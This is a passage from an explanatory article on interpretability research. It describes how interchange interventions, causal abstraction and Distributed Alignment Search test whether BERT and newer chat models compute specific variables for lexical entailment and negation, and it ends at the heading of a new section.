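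Geiger and colleagues' published data files give the sentences and swapped words for each example, so searching them for the 42 pairs could settle the matter for any pair that occurs only with "not" or only without it. A pair that occurs both ways would remain ambiguous unless the researchers released the subset itself. Their paper doesn't list the words in the three smaller subsets.

The table is also consistent with another explanation. Almost every general word appears on only one side, and none of the readable pairs appears in both orders, although MoNLI contains both orders of every pair. The hypothesis word alone is therefore enough to identify the lexical relation in all of these 95 pairs. The relation is forward if the word is "location", "insect", "thing", "instrument", "object" or "artist", and reverse otherwise. A vector that recorded only whether the hypothesis word was a broad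 category term would pass the same swaps, provided that later layers treated this as the lexical relation.

This possibility is serious because the vector is directly above the hypothesis word, after only three layers of processing. To test it, researchers would need a consistent subset in which the same hypothesis word occurs with both relations. "Dog" could be such a word, since it is more general than the premise word "pug" but more specific than the premise word "animal".

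The swaps do rule out the simplest account of how BERT might use the hypothesis word, in which the vector identifies the word and later layers compare it with the premise word. In one pair without negation, the base goes from "liquid" to "whiskey" and the source from "bee" to "insect". On this account, the later layers would compare "liquid" with "insect" after the swap and should not find an entailment, because liquids aren't insects. But INFER predicts entailment, and BERT must have given that answer, since both examples are in the consistent subset. The vector therefore supplied information that BERT could use with an unrelated premise word, and *lexrel* would be information of this kind.

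### What "partially embeds" can mean

In the abstract of the first version, Geiger and colleagues wrote that BERT "embeds modular, general theories of lexical entailment relations". The published version makes the weaker claim that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". They based this on the four subsets and on how few general words the largest one contained, which they took as a sign that it was a coherent region of meaning and not a random sample. The words are certainly not a random sample, but insects, places, musical instruments, dogs and drinks don't form an obvious semantic field.

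Geiger and colleagues stress that their results don't show that BERT departs from INFER outside the four subsets. They give several reasons why their method could have missed a better match:

- They tested every pair at only one location, so another location might have produced larger subsets.
- They assumed that BERT stores *lexrel* in the same place for every example, but the place could vary with the input.
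- They replaced whole vectors, though *lexrel* might occupy only some of the numbers in a vector.
- Their greedy search may have missed larger subsets in the graph they had.

Replacing whole vectors can also make a location that stores *lexrel* fail the test. Suppose some of the 768 numbers hold *lexrel*, others record whether "not" is present, and BERT uses both. The swap then copies both from the source, so the vector behaves as if it held only the answer and fails on every mixed pair. Distributed Alignment Search, a later method, addresses this problem by learning which directions in the vector carry a variable and replacing only those.

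"Partially" could describe quite different networks. BERT might have a single *lexrel* variable that works for most of MoNLI but fails on scattered pairs. One failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same consistent subset, so even a modest failure rate makes the subsets much smaller. If 92 per cent of all pairs had edges and the failures were randomly distributed, the largest clique would have only about 98 members. A subset of 98 is therefore compatible with an imperfect match across nearly the whole dataset or a perfect match in a small region and none elsewhere. The overall share of successful swaps would help to distinguish these cases, but Geiger and colleagues don't report it.

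Potts suggests that BERT might instead have several separate versions of INFER. The program in the slides first checks which cluster an example belongs to. For the first cluster, it computes a variable called *lexrel1* and reverses it if "not" is present. For the second, it does the same with *lexrel2*, and so on. The program gives the same labels as INFER on the clusters it covers. It lies between INFER and the patchwork of local rules described earlier, because it uses a separate variable for each cluster but still combines each one with negation in the regular way.

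In a network like this, the part that handles one cluster may be unable to use a vector from another, so swaps would succeed within clusters and often fail between them. If the network instead had a single, imperfect *lexrel*, swaps would fail about as often between the four subsets as among other examples. Geiger and colleagues tested every pair at the location, including all the swaps needed for this comparison, but they published only the sizes of the subsets and the words in the largest.

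## Testing a tree-shaped algorithm on quantified sentences

INFER has only one internal variable, but algorithms for longer sentences need several, some of them computed from others. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested BERT against an algorithm with 14 variables arranged in a tree.

### Causal abstraction

The small network that adds three digits illustrates the test. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's sum of the first two digits with the source's changes the network's output from 6 to 12. An algorithm that starts by adding those two digits gives the same result after the same swap, since 9 + 3 = 12.

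This swap alone doesn't single out that algorithm. An algorithm that adds the last two digits first also gives 12 when its intermediate sum comes from 4, 5, 6, since 1 + 11 = 12. So does one that adds the first and third digits first, since 2 + 10 = 12. All three agree because each source digit exceeds the matching base digit by the same amount. With 4, 6, 8 as the source, the three algorithms give 13, 15 and 14 respectively, and the network also gives 13.

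An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the same changes have matching effects on both, whatever the inputs. Whether this holds depends on the alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network. A variable can correspond to hundreds of numbers in the network, and some parts of the network can correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The algorithm leaves out these details but keeps the causal structure, meaning which intermediate results affect which others, and how. If the algorithm has several variables, the effects must also match when researchers change more than one at once.

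### A dataset labelled by a tree

The 14-variable algorithm solves Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset of artificial English sentences. Every sentence follows the same template: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and the negation is "does not". Each of the other positions has 100 possible words. The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional, and a filler token marks each missing word so that each position always has the same role. The template allows about 33 trillion sentences.

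Any two different nouns count as unrelated in MQNLI, as do any two different verbs, adjectives or adverbs, so a model doesn't need to know that flowers are plants. The difficulty lies in the number of steps between the words and the answer. A program labels each example using natural logic, working up from the smallest phrases. In one example, the premise is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The main steps are:

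| Part of the sentence | In the premise | In the hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | stale bread | bread | first entails second |
| Verb and adverb | happily eats | eats | first entails second |
| Verb phrase with its object | happily eats some stale bread | eats some bread | first entails second |
| The same with negation | happily eats some stale bread | does not eat some bread | cannot both hold |
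| Subject noun phrase | baker | angry baker | second entails first |
| Whole sentence | every baker happily eats… | some angry baker does not eat… | contradiction |

The tree has 14 nodes between the words and the answer. Eleven hold a relation between two words or phrases, like those in the table. The other three, one for each pair of quantifiers and one for the negation, record how their operators change a relation that passes through them.

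Geiger and colleagues used the hardest available split of the data, with 500,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The training set has just enough information for a simple symbolic learner to solve the whole test set. To meet the fairness condition from 2019, they added to each full example 11 pairs of words or phrases from it, labelled with their relations.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
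|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Tree network | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| Task-specific tree network | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| BiLSTM | 99.4 | 46.3 |
| BERT | 100.0 | 88.5 |

The BiLSTM fitted nearly all of its training examples but failed on the test. BERT did better than even the task-specific tree network, whose design builds in the alignment between the two sentences' phrases. But without the labelled phrases in its training data, BERT's test score fell to 54.5 per cent, about the same as CBOW's. Those phrases gave BERT the intermediate results, although not where in the network to store them.

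BERT can't be following the tree-shaped algorithm on every example, because the algorithm would score 100 per cent and BERT scores less. The structural test checks whether BERT computes any of the tree's intermediate results and uses them as the algorithm does.

### One hypothesis for each node

The researchers tested one node at a time. For the object noun phrase, they treated the algorithm as first finding the relation between the two object noun phrases, then working out the answer from this relation and the rest of the sentences. A swap for this node could go as follows.

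1. The base has the premise "every silly professor sells not every book" and the hypothesis "every silly professor sells not every chair". "Book" and "chair" are unrelated, so the answer is neutral.
2. The source is the example about the bakers. "Stale bread" entails "bread", and the answer is contradiction.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but changes the relation between the object noun phrases from "unrelated" to "first entails second". A professor who sells not every book leaves some book unsold. If every book were a chair, that professor would also leave a chair unsold, so the answer becomes entailment.
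4. The researcher runs BERT on the source and saves the vector at layer 4 above "stale". This vector then replaces the one at the same place in the base, where there is a filler token instead of an adjective. BERT agrees with the algorithm if its answer changes to entailment.

If BERT doesn't use the vector, it should still answer "neutral". It should answer "contradiction" if the vector holds only the source's final answer, and "entailment" if the vector holds the relation between the noun phrases.

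However, this pair can't separate the noun phrase from the larger phrase that contains it, because "happily eats some stale bread" also entails "eats some bread". A source with "no" could separate them. "Stale bread" entails "bread", but the entailment is reversed in the larger phrase, where "eats no bread" entails "eats no stale bread", so the two nodes would have different values.

Geiger and colleagues used 1,000 examples, which give a million ordered pairs. For each node, they chose the token positions by hand and tested them at every layer of BERT except the last. The resulting 154 experiments took more than an hour each on average. As with MoNLI, they looked for consistent subsets and required some swaps to change the output.

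They found that BERT implemented parts of the tree, while the BiLSTM showed no such structure. This fits the test scores, since BERT was also the model that generalised. With only two models, though, we can't tell what produced the structure, because BERT differs from the BiLSTM in architecture, size and pretraining.

### Readable almost everywhere, effective in few places

The best location for the object noun phrase was the layer 4 vector above the premise's adjective. That vector had passed through enough layers to include information from the other three words that determine the relation, two of which are in the hypothesis.

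Linear probes could read the relation between the object noun phrases from nearly every location in BERT, while swaps had the predicted effect in only a few. Using the probes alone would therefore have left dozens of equally plausible locations for this one variable. The researchers do describe the two methods' trends as similar for nouns, verbs and whole phrases.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the probes' high accuracy. There are about 102 million possible pairs of object noun phrases, and the researchers trained each probe on 12,800 examples. The probes also scored close to chance on the control task for this node, so their high accuracy on the real task must come from BERT's vectors.

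A more likely explanation is that each layer of a transformer can copy information from any token to any other, whether or not later layers need it there. A probe detects all of these copies, including those the model doesn't use, like the sum in the adding network.

However, BERT may use a location even if a swap there doesn't change the answer. Suppose two vectors hold the relation and later layers use both. If a researcher replaces only one, the other still has the old value, and the answer may not change. Tested this way, both vectors would look unimportant. The intervention map therefore shows where a swap is enough to control the answer, which may be only some of the places that contribute to it.

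Another common method, feature attribution, scores each part of a network by how much it contributed to the output. For example, the adding network's unit for the first two digits would get a score. Geiger and colleagues object that such a score doesn't show what information the unit holds or which earlier results the network combined to produce that information.

### Why separate matches don't add up to a tree

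In the algorithm, the relation between the noun phrases feeds into the relation between the verb phrases, which feeds into the answer. Tests of single nodes can't establish that BERT has the same chain, even if every node passes on some examples.

One problem is that each node has its own consistent subset, and these subsets need not overlap. If each of the 14 variables fitted BERT on 80 per cent of examples, and the exceptions were independent, all 14 would fit at once on only about 4 per cent.

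The best locations for different nodes might also be incompatible. Two nodes could have their best results at the same vector, but an alignment has to give each variable its own part of the network. The best location for a large phrase could also be in an earlier layer than the best location for a smaller phrase inside it. Information in BERT flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so BERT could not be computing the larger phrase's value from the smaller phrase's value at those locations.

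Finally, a network can respond correctly to each change alone but fail when two are made at once. In the example about the professors, changing the noun-phrase relation to "first entails second" should turn "neutral" into "entailment". If the researcher also uses a third example to change the verb relation to "unrelated", the answer should return to "neutral". Single swaps never produce this combination. To test the tree as a whole, researchers would need one alignment for all the nodes and swaps that combine several sources.

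### Training a network to follow the algorithm

The 2021 talk ended with the question of whether researchers could use swaps during training to give a network the structure they want. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this, called interchange intervention training. Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong answers to its inputs, and the new method also penalises it for wrong answers after a swap.

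As in the condition for BERT and INFER, let C(*b* ← *s*) be the algorithm's output after a swap with base *b* and source *s*, and N(*b* ← *s*) the network's. The added loss is

Σ Loss(C(*b* ← *s*), N(*b* ← *s*))

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of inputs, or in practice a sample of them. For MQNLI, Loss is the usual penalty for classifiers, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Each update adjusts the network's processing of both inputs, since the swapped vector comes from the source.

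No term in the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. The network then matches the algorithm on every swap, and the algorithm, with that one variable, is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse doesn't hold, because a network can give the right label without being completely certain of it.

A tiny network for "A and B" shows why the extra penalty can matter even when all the answers are right. A and B are each 1 if true and 0 if false. One unit holds 0.45A + 0.05B, another holds 0.05A + 0.5B, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. This gives the right answer for all four combinations of A and B. If both are true, for instance, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05.

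If the base is "A false, B true", the source is "A true, B false", and we swap the first unit, the algorithm takes A from the source and B from the base. Both are true, so the algorithm outputs "true". But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network fails on six of the 32 possible swaps because it depends on the small contribution that each unit gets from the other input. After one training step on a swap, it passes all 32 and still gives the correct output for all four inputs.

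### The induced structure on MQNLI

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on MQNLI, this time without the labelled phrases. They chose one variable, the relation between the two verb phrases with their objects, and tried aligning it with the vector above the premise's verb at layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In each round of training, they paired each of 50,000 bases with 20 sources, and tried to choose the sources so that half the swaps should change the answer.

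When they placed the variable at layer 6 or later, BERT reached almost 100 per cent on both ordinary test questions and swaps. Accuracy was lower at earlier layers. They don't say why, but by an early layer the model has had few steps in which to combine information from all the words in both phrases into one vector.

The most informative comparison is with data augmentation, which used the same knowledge of the task but changed only the inputs. The researchers replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, used the algorithm to label the result and trained BERT on it. BERT then answered every question correctly, but swapping internal representations at the chosen location rarely had the predicted effect. So BERT can learn to answer them all correctly without storing the variable where the alignment puts it.

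The evidence supports a narrower claim than Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that interchange training is necessary for a model that is both accurate and interpretable. Interchange training pushed BERT to keep the variable above the premise's verb, while data augmentation let it store the variable elsewhere or across several locations. The researchers looked for the variable only above the premise's verb, so the model trained with data augmentation might have had an equally regular structure elsewhere. To find out, they would have had to search its other locations, as they did in 2021.

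### When induced structure generalises

An image experiment in the same paper tests separately whether information is readable, whether the network passes the swaps in training, and whether it generalises. Each image has four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. In training, certain digits never appear in certain positions, and the test uses those missing combinations. All the networks below answered more than 99 per cent of their training images correctly.

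| Training method | Correct answers on the test (%) | Swaps with the predicted result on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, plus making each digit readable by a linear classifier | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange training, swaps within one position | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| Interchange training, swaps between positions too | 93.9 | 94.9 |

In the second row, the researchers trained the network and the linear classifiers together, so that the classifiers could decode each digit from the part of the network aligned with that digit. This did not improve the network's answers on the test.

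The fourth network passed 99.5 per cent of the swaps on its training data but still failed the test almost completely. So matching the algorithm on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee matching it on new ones, even when researchers have trained the network to match it. The same caution applies to consistent subsets found in a network after ordinary training.

Swaps between positions were responsible for the improvement, probably because they supplied something close to the missing combinations. If a 2 never appears at the top right in training, a swap can still take the network's representation of a 2 from the bottom left and put it there. Data augmentation does much the same with pieces of the images, and it worked nearly as well. The last network therefore succeeded partly because its training was varied, as in the SCAN and COGS experiments.

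The MQNLI result shows that BERT's architecture can hold the verb-phrase relation in a single vector and use it as the algorithm does. A failure to find this structure in an ordinarily trained BERT is therefore not due to a limit of the architecture. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces the structure, or that the network in the experiment computes the relation from the smaller phrases below it in the tree, since the researchers trained and tested only one variable.

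A network trained to store a variable at a known location can also serve as a positive control for search methods. If a method can't find the variable there, its failure to find it in an ordinary network is only weak evidence that the variable is absent. But this control would be too easy for many methods, because the training puts the variable in a whole vector above one token, and an ordinary network might not store it so neatly.

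## Finding variables spread across many neurons

In the BERT experiments on MoNLI and MQNLI, researchers swapped whole vectors. This is too coarse if a vector holds more than one piece of information, because the swap copies all of it. Swapping only some of the vector's numbers (its neurons) is more precise, but it works only if each variable has neurons of its own. Ordinary training doesn't require that. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that neural representations often lie along overlapping directions that don't line up with single neurons.

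### An example with two neurons

In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another tiny network for "A and B", again with 1 for true and 0 for false. With rounded weights, its two neurons hold

*h*₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B

*h*₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B

and the network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when A and B are both true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

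Suppose the base has A false and B true, and we want to replace only A with its value from a source where A is true. Both inputs to the algorithm are then true, so it outputs "true". The table shows the network's sum after three kinds of swap, for two possible sources.

| What we swap | Source with A and B true | Source with A true, B false |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 1.88, true | 1.28, false |
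| The first neuron | 1.54, false | 1.88, true |
| The component along (0.94, 0.34) | 1.88, true | 1.88, true |

The whole-vector swap fails with the second source because it copies B as well as A. The first-neuron swap fails with the first source because part of A's contribution is in the second neuron. The last swap works because A's contribution is always along the direction (0.94, 0.34), at right angles to B's, which is along (−0.34, 0.94).

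For the second source, the base vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source vector is (0.94, 0.34), so the difference between them is (1.28, −0.60). Its component along A's direction is 0.94 × 1.28 + 0.34 × (−0.60), or about 1. Adding 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector gives (0.60, 1.28), the same vector the network computes when A and B are both true. The network therefore matches the algorithm without retraining when we swap the component along A's direction.

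### Distributed Alignment Search

In a trained language model, nobody knows the right direction in advance, and a variable may need several. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which the same 2023 paper introduced, learns them from examples. Let **B** be a matrix whose *k* columns are directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis). The swap is

*h*_new = *h*_base + **B** **B**ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

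Multiplying by **B**ᵀ gives the difference between the two vectors along each of the *k* directions, and multiplying by **B** turns those *k* numbers back into a vector. The part of the base vector at right angles to the *k* directions stays the same. If *k* equals the number of entries in the vector, the intervention swaps the whole vector, and if each column of **B** picks out one neuron, it swaps those neurons.

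The researcher then proceeds in these steps:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a location in the network and a number of directions *k*.
2. Draw a base and a source, and work out the algorithm's output on the base when the variable takes its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs, apply the swap and let the run on the base continue.
4. Adjust **B** slightly so that the network gives the algorithm's output a higher probability, leaving the network's own weights frozen.
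5. Repeat for many pairs, then fix **B** and test it on new ones.

The fourth step uses the same kind of loss as interchange intervention training. That method changes the network to fit the algorithm, whereas DAS changes only the hypothesis about where the variable is.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With N(*b* ← *s*) for the network's output after a swap and C(*b* ← *s*) for the algorithm's, the IIA over a set *D* of base and source pairs is

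IIA = (number of pairs in *D* with N(*b* ← *s*) = C(*b* ← *s*)) / |*D*|

An IIA of 100 per cent means that the network matched the algorithm on every pair tested. A useless location often scores well above zero. On MoNLI, for example, swapping a vector that BERT doesn't use would score about 50 per cent for *lexrel*, because half of all pairs have the same lexical relation, so their answers should not change. Scores in between are harder to interpret, partly because a network can represent different quantities on different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) concluded that a small model that adds three numbers does this.

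Researchers originally had to choose *k*, the number of directions to swap, by trial and error. Boundless DAS, a version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns *k*. Swapping many directions can still fail, however. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to find the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. In two versions of a model, Boundless DAS selected just over half of the vector's directions, but swapping them produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of new problems.

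Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with the carried digit in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind. At the best layer, DAS reached an IIA of 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 35 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, which was no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture. DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the correct option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best IIA was 91 per cent with DAS and 68 per cent with whole-vector swaps. When the variable was the answer letter itself, whole-vector swaps reached 100 per cent, so the coarser method is adequate when a vector holds nothing else that matters.

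### DAS on MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to a BERT model that they had fine-tuned to label every MoNLI test example correctly. They searched only the opening marker's vector, and looked for both *lexrel* and the presence of "not" at once. At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 directions for each variable, the IIA was 100 per cent, compared with at most 56 per cent from swapping blocks of neurons at that layer. The DAS score is the best of three runs and was measured on the pairs used to learn the directions, so the score on new pairs may be somewhat lower.

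This is a much closer match than the 2020 experiment found, but it doesn't show that BERT had computed which word was more general. The researchers ran DAS again inside the 256 directions for *lexrel*, looking for the identity of one of the swapped words, and reached 98 per cent. They concluded that the directions held the identities of the two words and not an abstract relation between them. A swap that replaces both identities also replaces the relation that follows from them, so BERT can respond exactly as INFER predicts even if it compares the words only in a later layer.

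The result was different for a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both did not. DAS found directions for whether the first pair matched, but a second search within those directions for the identity of the first object did no better than chance. High IIA can therefore occur with either kind of representation, so researchers need further tests to tell which kind they have found.

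### A small algorithm for negation in current models

Doan and colleagues combined DAS with such tests in their November 2026 study of negation in general-purpose chat models, where a model reads several assumptions and a claim and answers T (true), F (false) or U (undetermined). They gave the models no fine-tuning for this task. Their proposed algorithm has two steps:

1. Look for an assumption that describes the same event as the claim, with the same subject, verb and object. If there is none, answer U.
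2. If there is one, compare its polarity, affirmative or negative, with the claim's. Answer T if they agree and F if they don't.

Let the assumption's polarity *p* and the claim's polarity *c* each be +1 if affirmative and −1 if negative. Their relative polarity is *ρ* = *p* × *c*, which is +1 when they agree. Let *m* be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The answer is T if *m* × *ρ* is +1, F if it is −1 and U if it is 0. Given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", *m* is 1 and *ρ* is −1, so the answer is F. If the claim is about PlaceB, *m* is 0, so the answer is U.

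The researchers looked for this algorithm in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, two of the three models that passed their behavioural tests. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between T and F 37 times as much as making the same change in an irrelevant assumption. For Phi-4 Mini, the shift was 15 times as large. Two of the models that failed, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered T almost every time.

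For each of the four variables, the researchers learned 64 directions at every second layer, once at the last token of the claim and once at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They trained on 700 events and tested on 150 others. The test events were new combinations of familiar names, verbs and objects, so the directions had to work for new events but not for new words.

### Controls that identify the variable

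A single successful swap rarely shows which variable it changed. Suppose the base has "John visited PlaceA" as both its assumption and its claim, so the answer is T. The table lists three sources that differ from this base only in polarity. The last three columns give the answer after a swap, depending on what the swapped directions encode.

| Source | Source's own answer | If they hold the claim's polarity | If they hold the assumption's polarity | If they hold relative polarity |
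|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim is negative | F | F | T | F |
| Both are negative | T | F | F | T |
| Only the assumption is negative | F | T | F | F |

If the directions hold the claim's polarity, the three answers should be F, F and T. Every other column differs from this in at least one row. The third row alone separates the claim's polarity from both alternatives, but its predicted answer is T, which the model would also give if the swap had no effect. The other rows are therefore needed too. Doan and colleagues call tests of this kind variable-identifying controls.

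They also designed controls for event matching. Suppose the base has the assumption "John visited PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceB", so its answer is U. The source has the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", so its answer is F. If the swap transfers only the fact that the events match, the model should output T, because both of the base's sentences are affirmative. If the swap copies the source's answer, the model should output F.

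In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier form of this idea to facts about cities. If certain directions hold a city's continent, copying the values along them from Tokyo to Paris should change the model's answer about Paris's continent from Europe to Asia, but leave its answer about the language as French. Their main score averages success on these two tests.

For each variable, Doan and colleagues instead report the IIA on the worst of its identifying controls. An average could hide the result that matters most. If a set of directions scored 100 per cent on two controls and 30 on the third, the average would be 77 per cent, although the third control might be the only one that rules out a particular rival. These are the worst-control scores at the best layer for each variable:

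| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim (%) | Qwen3-8B, end of claim (%) | Phi-4 Mini, answer position (%) | Qwen3-8B, answer position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Event matching | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

The pattern is consistent with the models computing relative polarity in stages. In both models, the best layer for relative polarity at the end of the claim comes after the best layers for the two polarities that determine it. By the answer position, the two separate polarities are much harder to identify, as we would expect if the models had already combined them.

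### Do the models depend on these directions?

A learned swap may control a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, and researchers dispute how often this happens. Doan and colleagues therefore also tested whether disturbing the learned directions lowers the model's accuracy. They replaced the vector's component along those directions with the component from a randomly chosen example, whatever the variable's value in that example. They then did the same with 64 random directions and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases.

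Disturbing the learned directions at the end of the claim lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 percentage points more than disturbing random ones, so the models evidently depend on something in these directions. If a variable has two equally common values, a random replacement leaves its value unchanged about half the time, so accuracy should fall by around 50 points if the answer depends completely on that variable.

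A further check shows that the swaps do more than damage the models. When the source had the same polarity as the base but usually described a different event, the models still gave the correct answer 88 to 98 per cent of the time. When the source had the opposite polarity, they gave the answer predicted by the algorithm 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

This test alone can't identify the variable. At Qwen3-8B's answer position, disturbing the directions learned for the assumption's polarity reduced performance by 53 points more than disturbing random ones. But those directions scored only 15.3 per cent on their worst control, so the model depended on them for something other than the assumption's polarity alone.

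### Changing two variables at once

Testing event matching and relative polarity separately doesn't show that the model combines them, so Doan and colleagues swapped both at once, which the MQNLI experiments had not done. The base had no matching event, so its answer was U. One source supplied a match, and the other supplied a polarity relation. The second source had no matching event either, so its answer was U. Under the algorithm, the two swaps together should change the base's answer to T or F.

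| Model and predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps (%) | Both swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini, F | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini, T | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, F | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, T | 2.8 | 98.5 |

Neither swap was enough alone, so the two sets of directions interact. The researchers take this as support for the idea that event matching determines whether relative polarity affects the answer. They add that the result doesn't show that the model multiplies the two values, or that relative polarity means the same thing in matching and non-matching contexts.

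### Where the match breaks down

Another experiment tested whether relative polarity keeps its meaning. Every base had a matching event. Some sources had one and others didn't, and each source had either the same relative polarity as its base or the opposite one. The researchers swapped only the directions for relative polarity, so the answer should have reversed when the source's relative polarity was opposite to the base's and stayed the same otherwise.

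| Source | Predicted effect | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim (%) | Phi-4 Mini, answer position (%) | Qwen3-8B, end of claim (%) | Qwen3-8B, answer position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, same relation | no change | 85.5 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Matching, opposite relation | reversal | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Not matching, same relation | no change | 13.5 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Not matching, opposite relation | reversal | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

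When the source had no matching event, the swap nearly always reversed the answer, even when the source and base had the same relative polarity. So the success in the last row is not evidence that the model read the source's value.

The training data could have caused this. When the researchers trained these directions, every non-matching source they paired with a matching base had the opposite relation, so reversing the answer was always correct. For example, suppose the model answers T when a total is above zero and F when it is below. For a base whose answer is T, the learned directions contribute +2 to the total and the rest of the vector contributes −1. For a base whose answer is F, the signs are reversed. If non-matching sources contribute 0 along the learned directions whatever their polarities, replacing the base's contribution with the source's leaves −1 or +1, which reverses the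 answer every time. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they note that a different set of directions might transfer properly.

The failure also weakens the evidence from the joint swaps. Supplying a match alone should make the model answer according to the base's own polarities, and in the controls for event matching it usually does. But no single swap produced the target more than 12.5 per cent of the time, so the targets must nearly always have been the opposite of what the base's polarities implied. A second swap that reversed the answer regardless of its source's value would therefore also have produced the target. Joint swaps in which the second source sometimes has the same relation as the base would show whether the second swap transfers its source's value or only reverses the answer.

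Results on matching examples are ambiguous in a more basic way, because the answer is T whenever relative polarity is +1 and F whenever it is −1. Directions that hold the model's decision between T and F would therefore pass the same swaps as directions that hold relative polarity. MoNLI's negated half has the same problem, which researchers can solve by including plain examples. Here they need examples without a matching event, where relative polarity still has a value but the answer is U. The transfer failed on those examples, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a model that has found no matching event doesn't need to compare polarities. Doan and colleagues accept that their scores near 100 per cent could come from a variable for the decision.

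### Other forms of negation and natural text

The researchers learned all the directions from sentences with "did not", then tested them without further training on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". When the source used "did not" and the base used another form, the worst-control IIA for relative polarity was at least 98.3 per cent. The result for "failed to" is impressive because the phrase contains no negation word. However, a variable for the decision between T and F would transfer just as well, because it needn't record how a sentence expresses negation.

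The separate polarities don't have this ambiguity, and they transferred less well. At the end of the claim, the score for the claim's polarity ranged from 59.9 to 87.6 per cent across the six forms in Phi-4 Mini and from 66.9 to 92.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B. "Failed to" had the lowest score in both models.

The test on natural text used 155 groups of four examples from MNLI. Each group covers the four combinations of affirmative and negative premise and hypothesis, and the correct answer is T when the polarities agree and F otherwise. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2 per cent of these examples correctly and Phi-4 Mini only 54.8 per cent. Swapping in the opposite relation at the answer position reversed the preference between T and F in 91.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 84.6 per cent for Phi-4 Mini. When the predicted letter also had to score higher than U, these figures fell to 83.2 and 65.3 per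 cent.

At the end of the claim, the same swap reversed the preference in only 41.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 62.0 per cent for Phi-4 Mini. Transfer to natural text is therefore strongest just before the model answers, where a variable for the decision is most likely to be found.

Event matching partly transferred to MNLI. With 101 further groups whose answers were all U, swapping the matching directions at the answer position changed T or F to U in 78 to 89 per cent of cases, and U to T or F in 64 to 66 per cent. Swapping the relative-polarity directions between the same examples made these changes in at most 14 per cent of cases. So on MNLI as well, the matching directions mainly control whether the model gives a definite answer, and the relative-polarity directions mainly control which definite answer it gives.

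None of this replicates the MoNLI result in newer models. The study only adds or removes negation and does not test monotonicity. Its algorithm has no variable for which of two words is more general. Because every MoNLI example swaps one word, the algorithm would treat the premise and hypothesis as different events and always output U. That would be correct for the neutral half of the dataset but wrong for every entailment, including the one from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers".

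A May 2026 study, *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, does include replacing words with more general and more specific ones. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas applied six kinds of edit, one at a time, to hypotheses given to four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. A classifier could identify the edit from the resulting changes in the models' vectors with 85 to 99 per cent accuracy. Adding the average change for an edit to a vector also shifted the predictions of three of the models.

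However, their example of a more general word is labelled "neutral", although hiring three new engineers entails hiring new staff. They also never combine such an edit with negation, so their results don't show whether these models reverse a lexical relation as INFER does.

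## How partial agreement is measured

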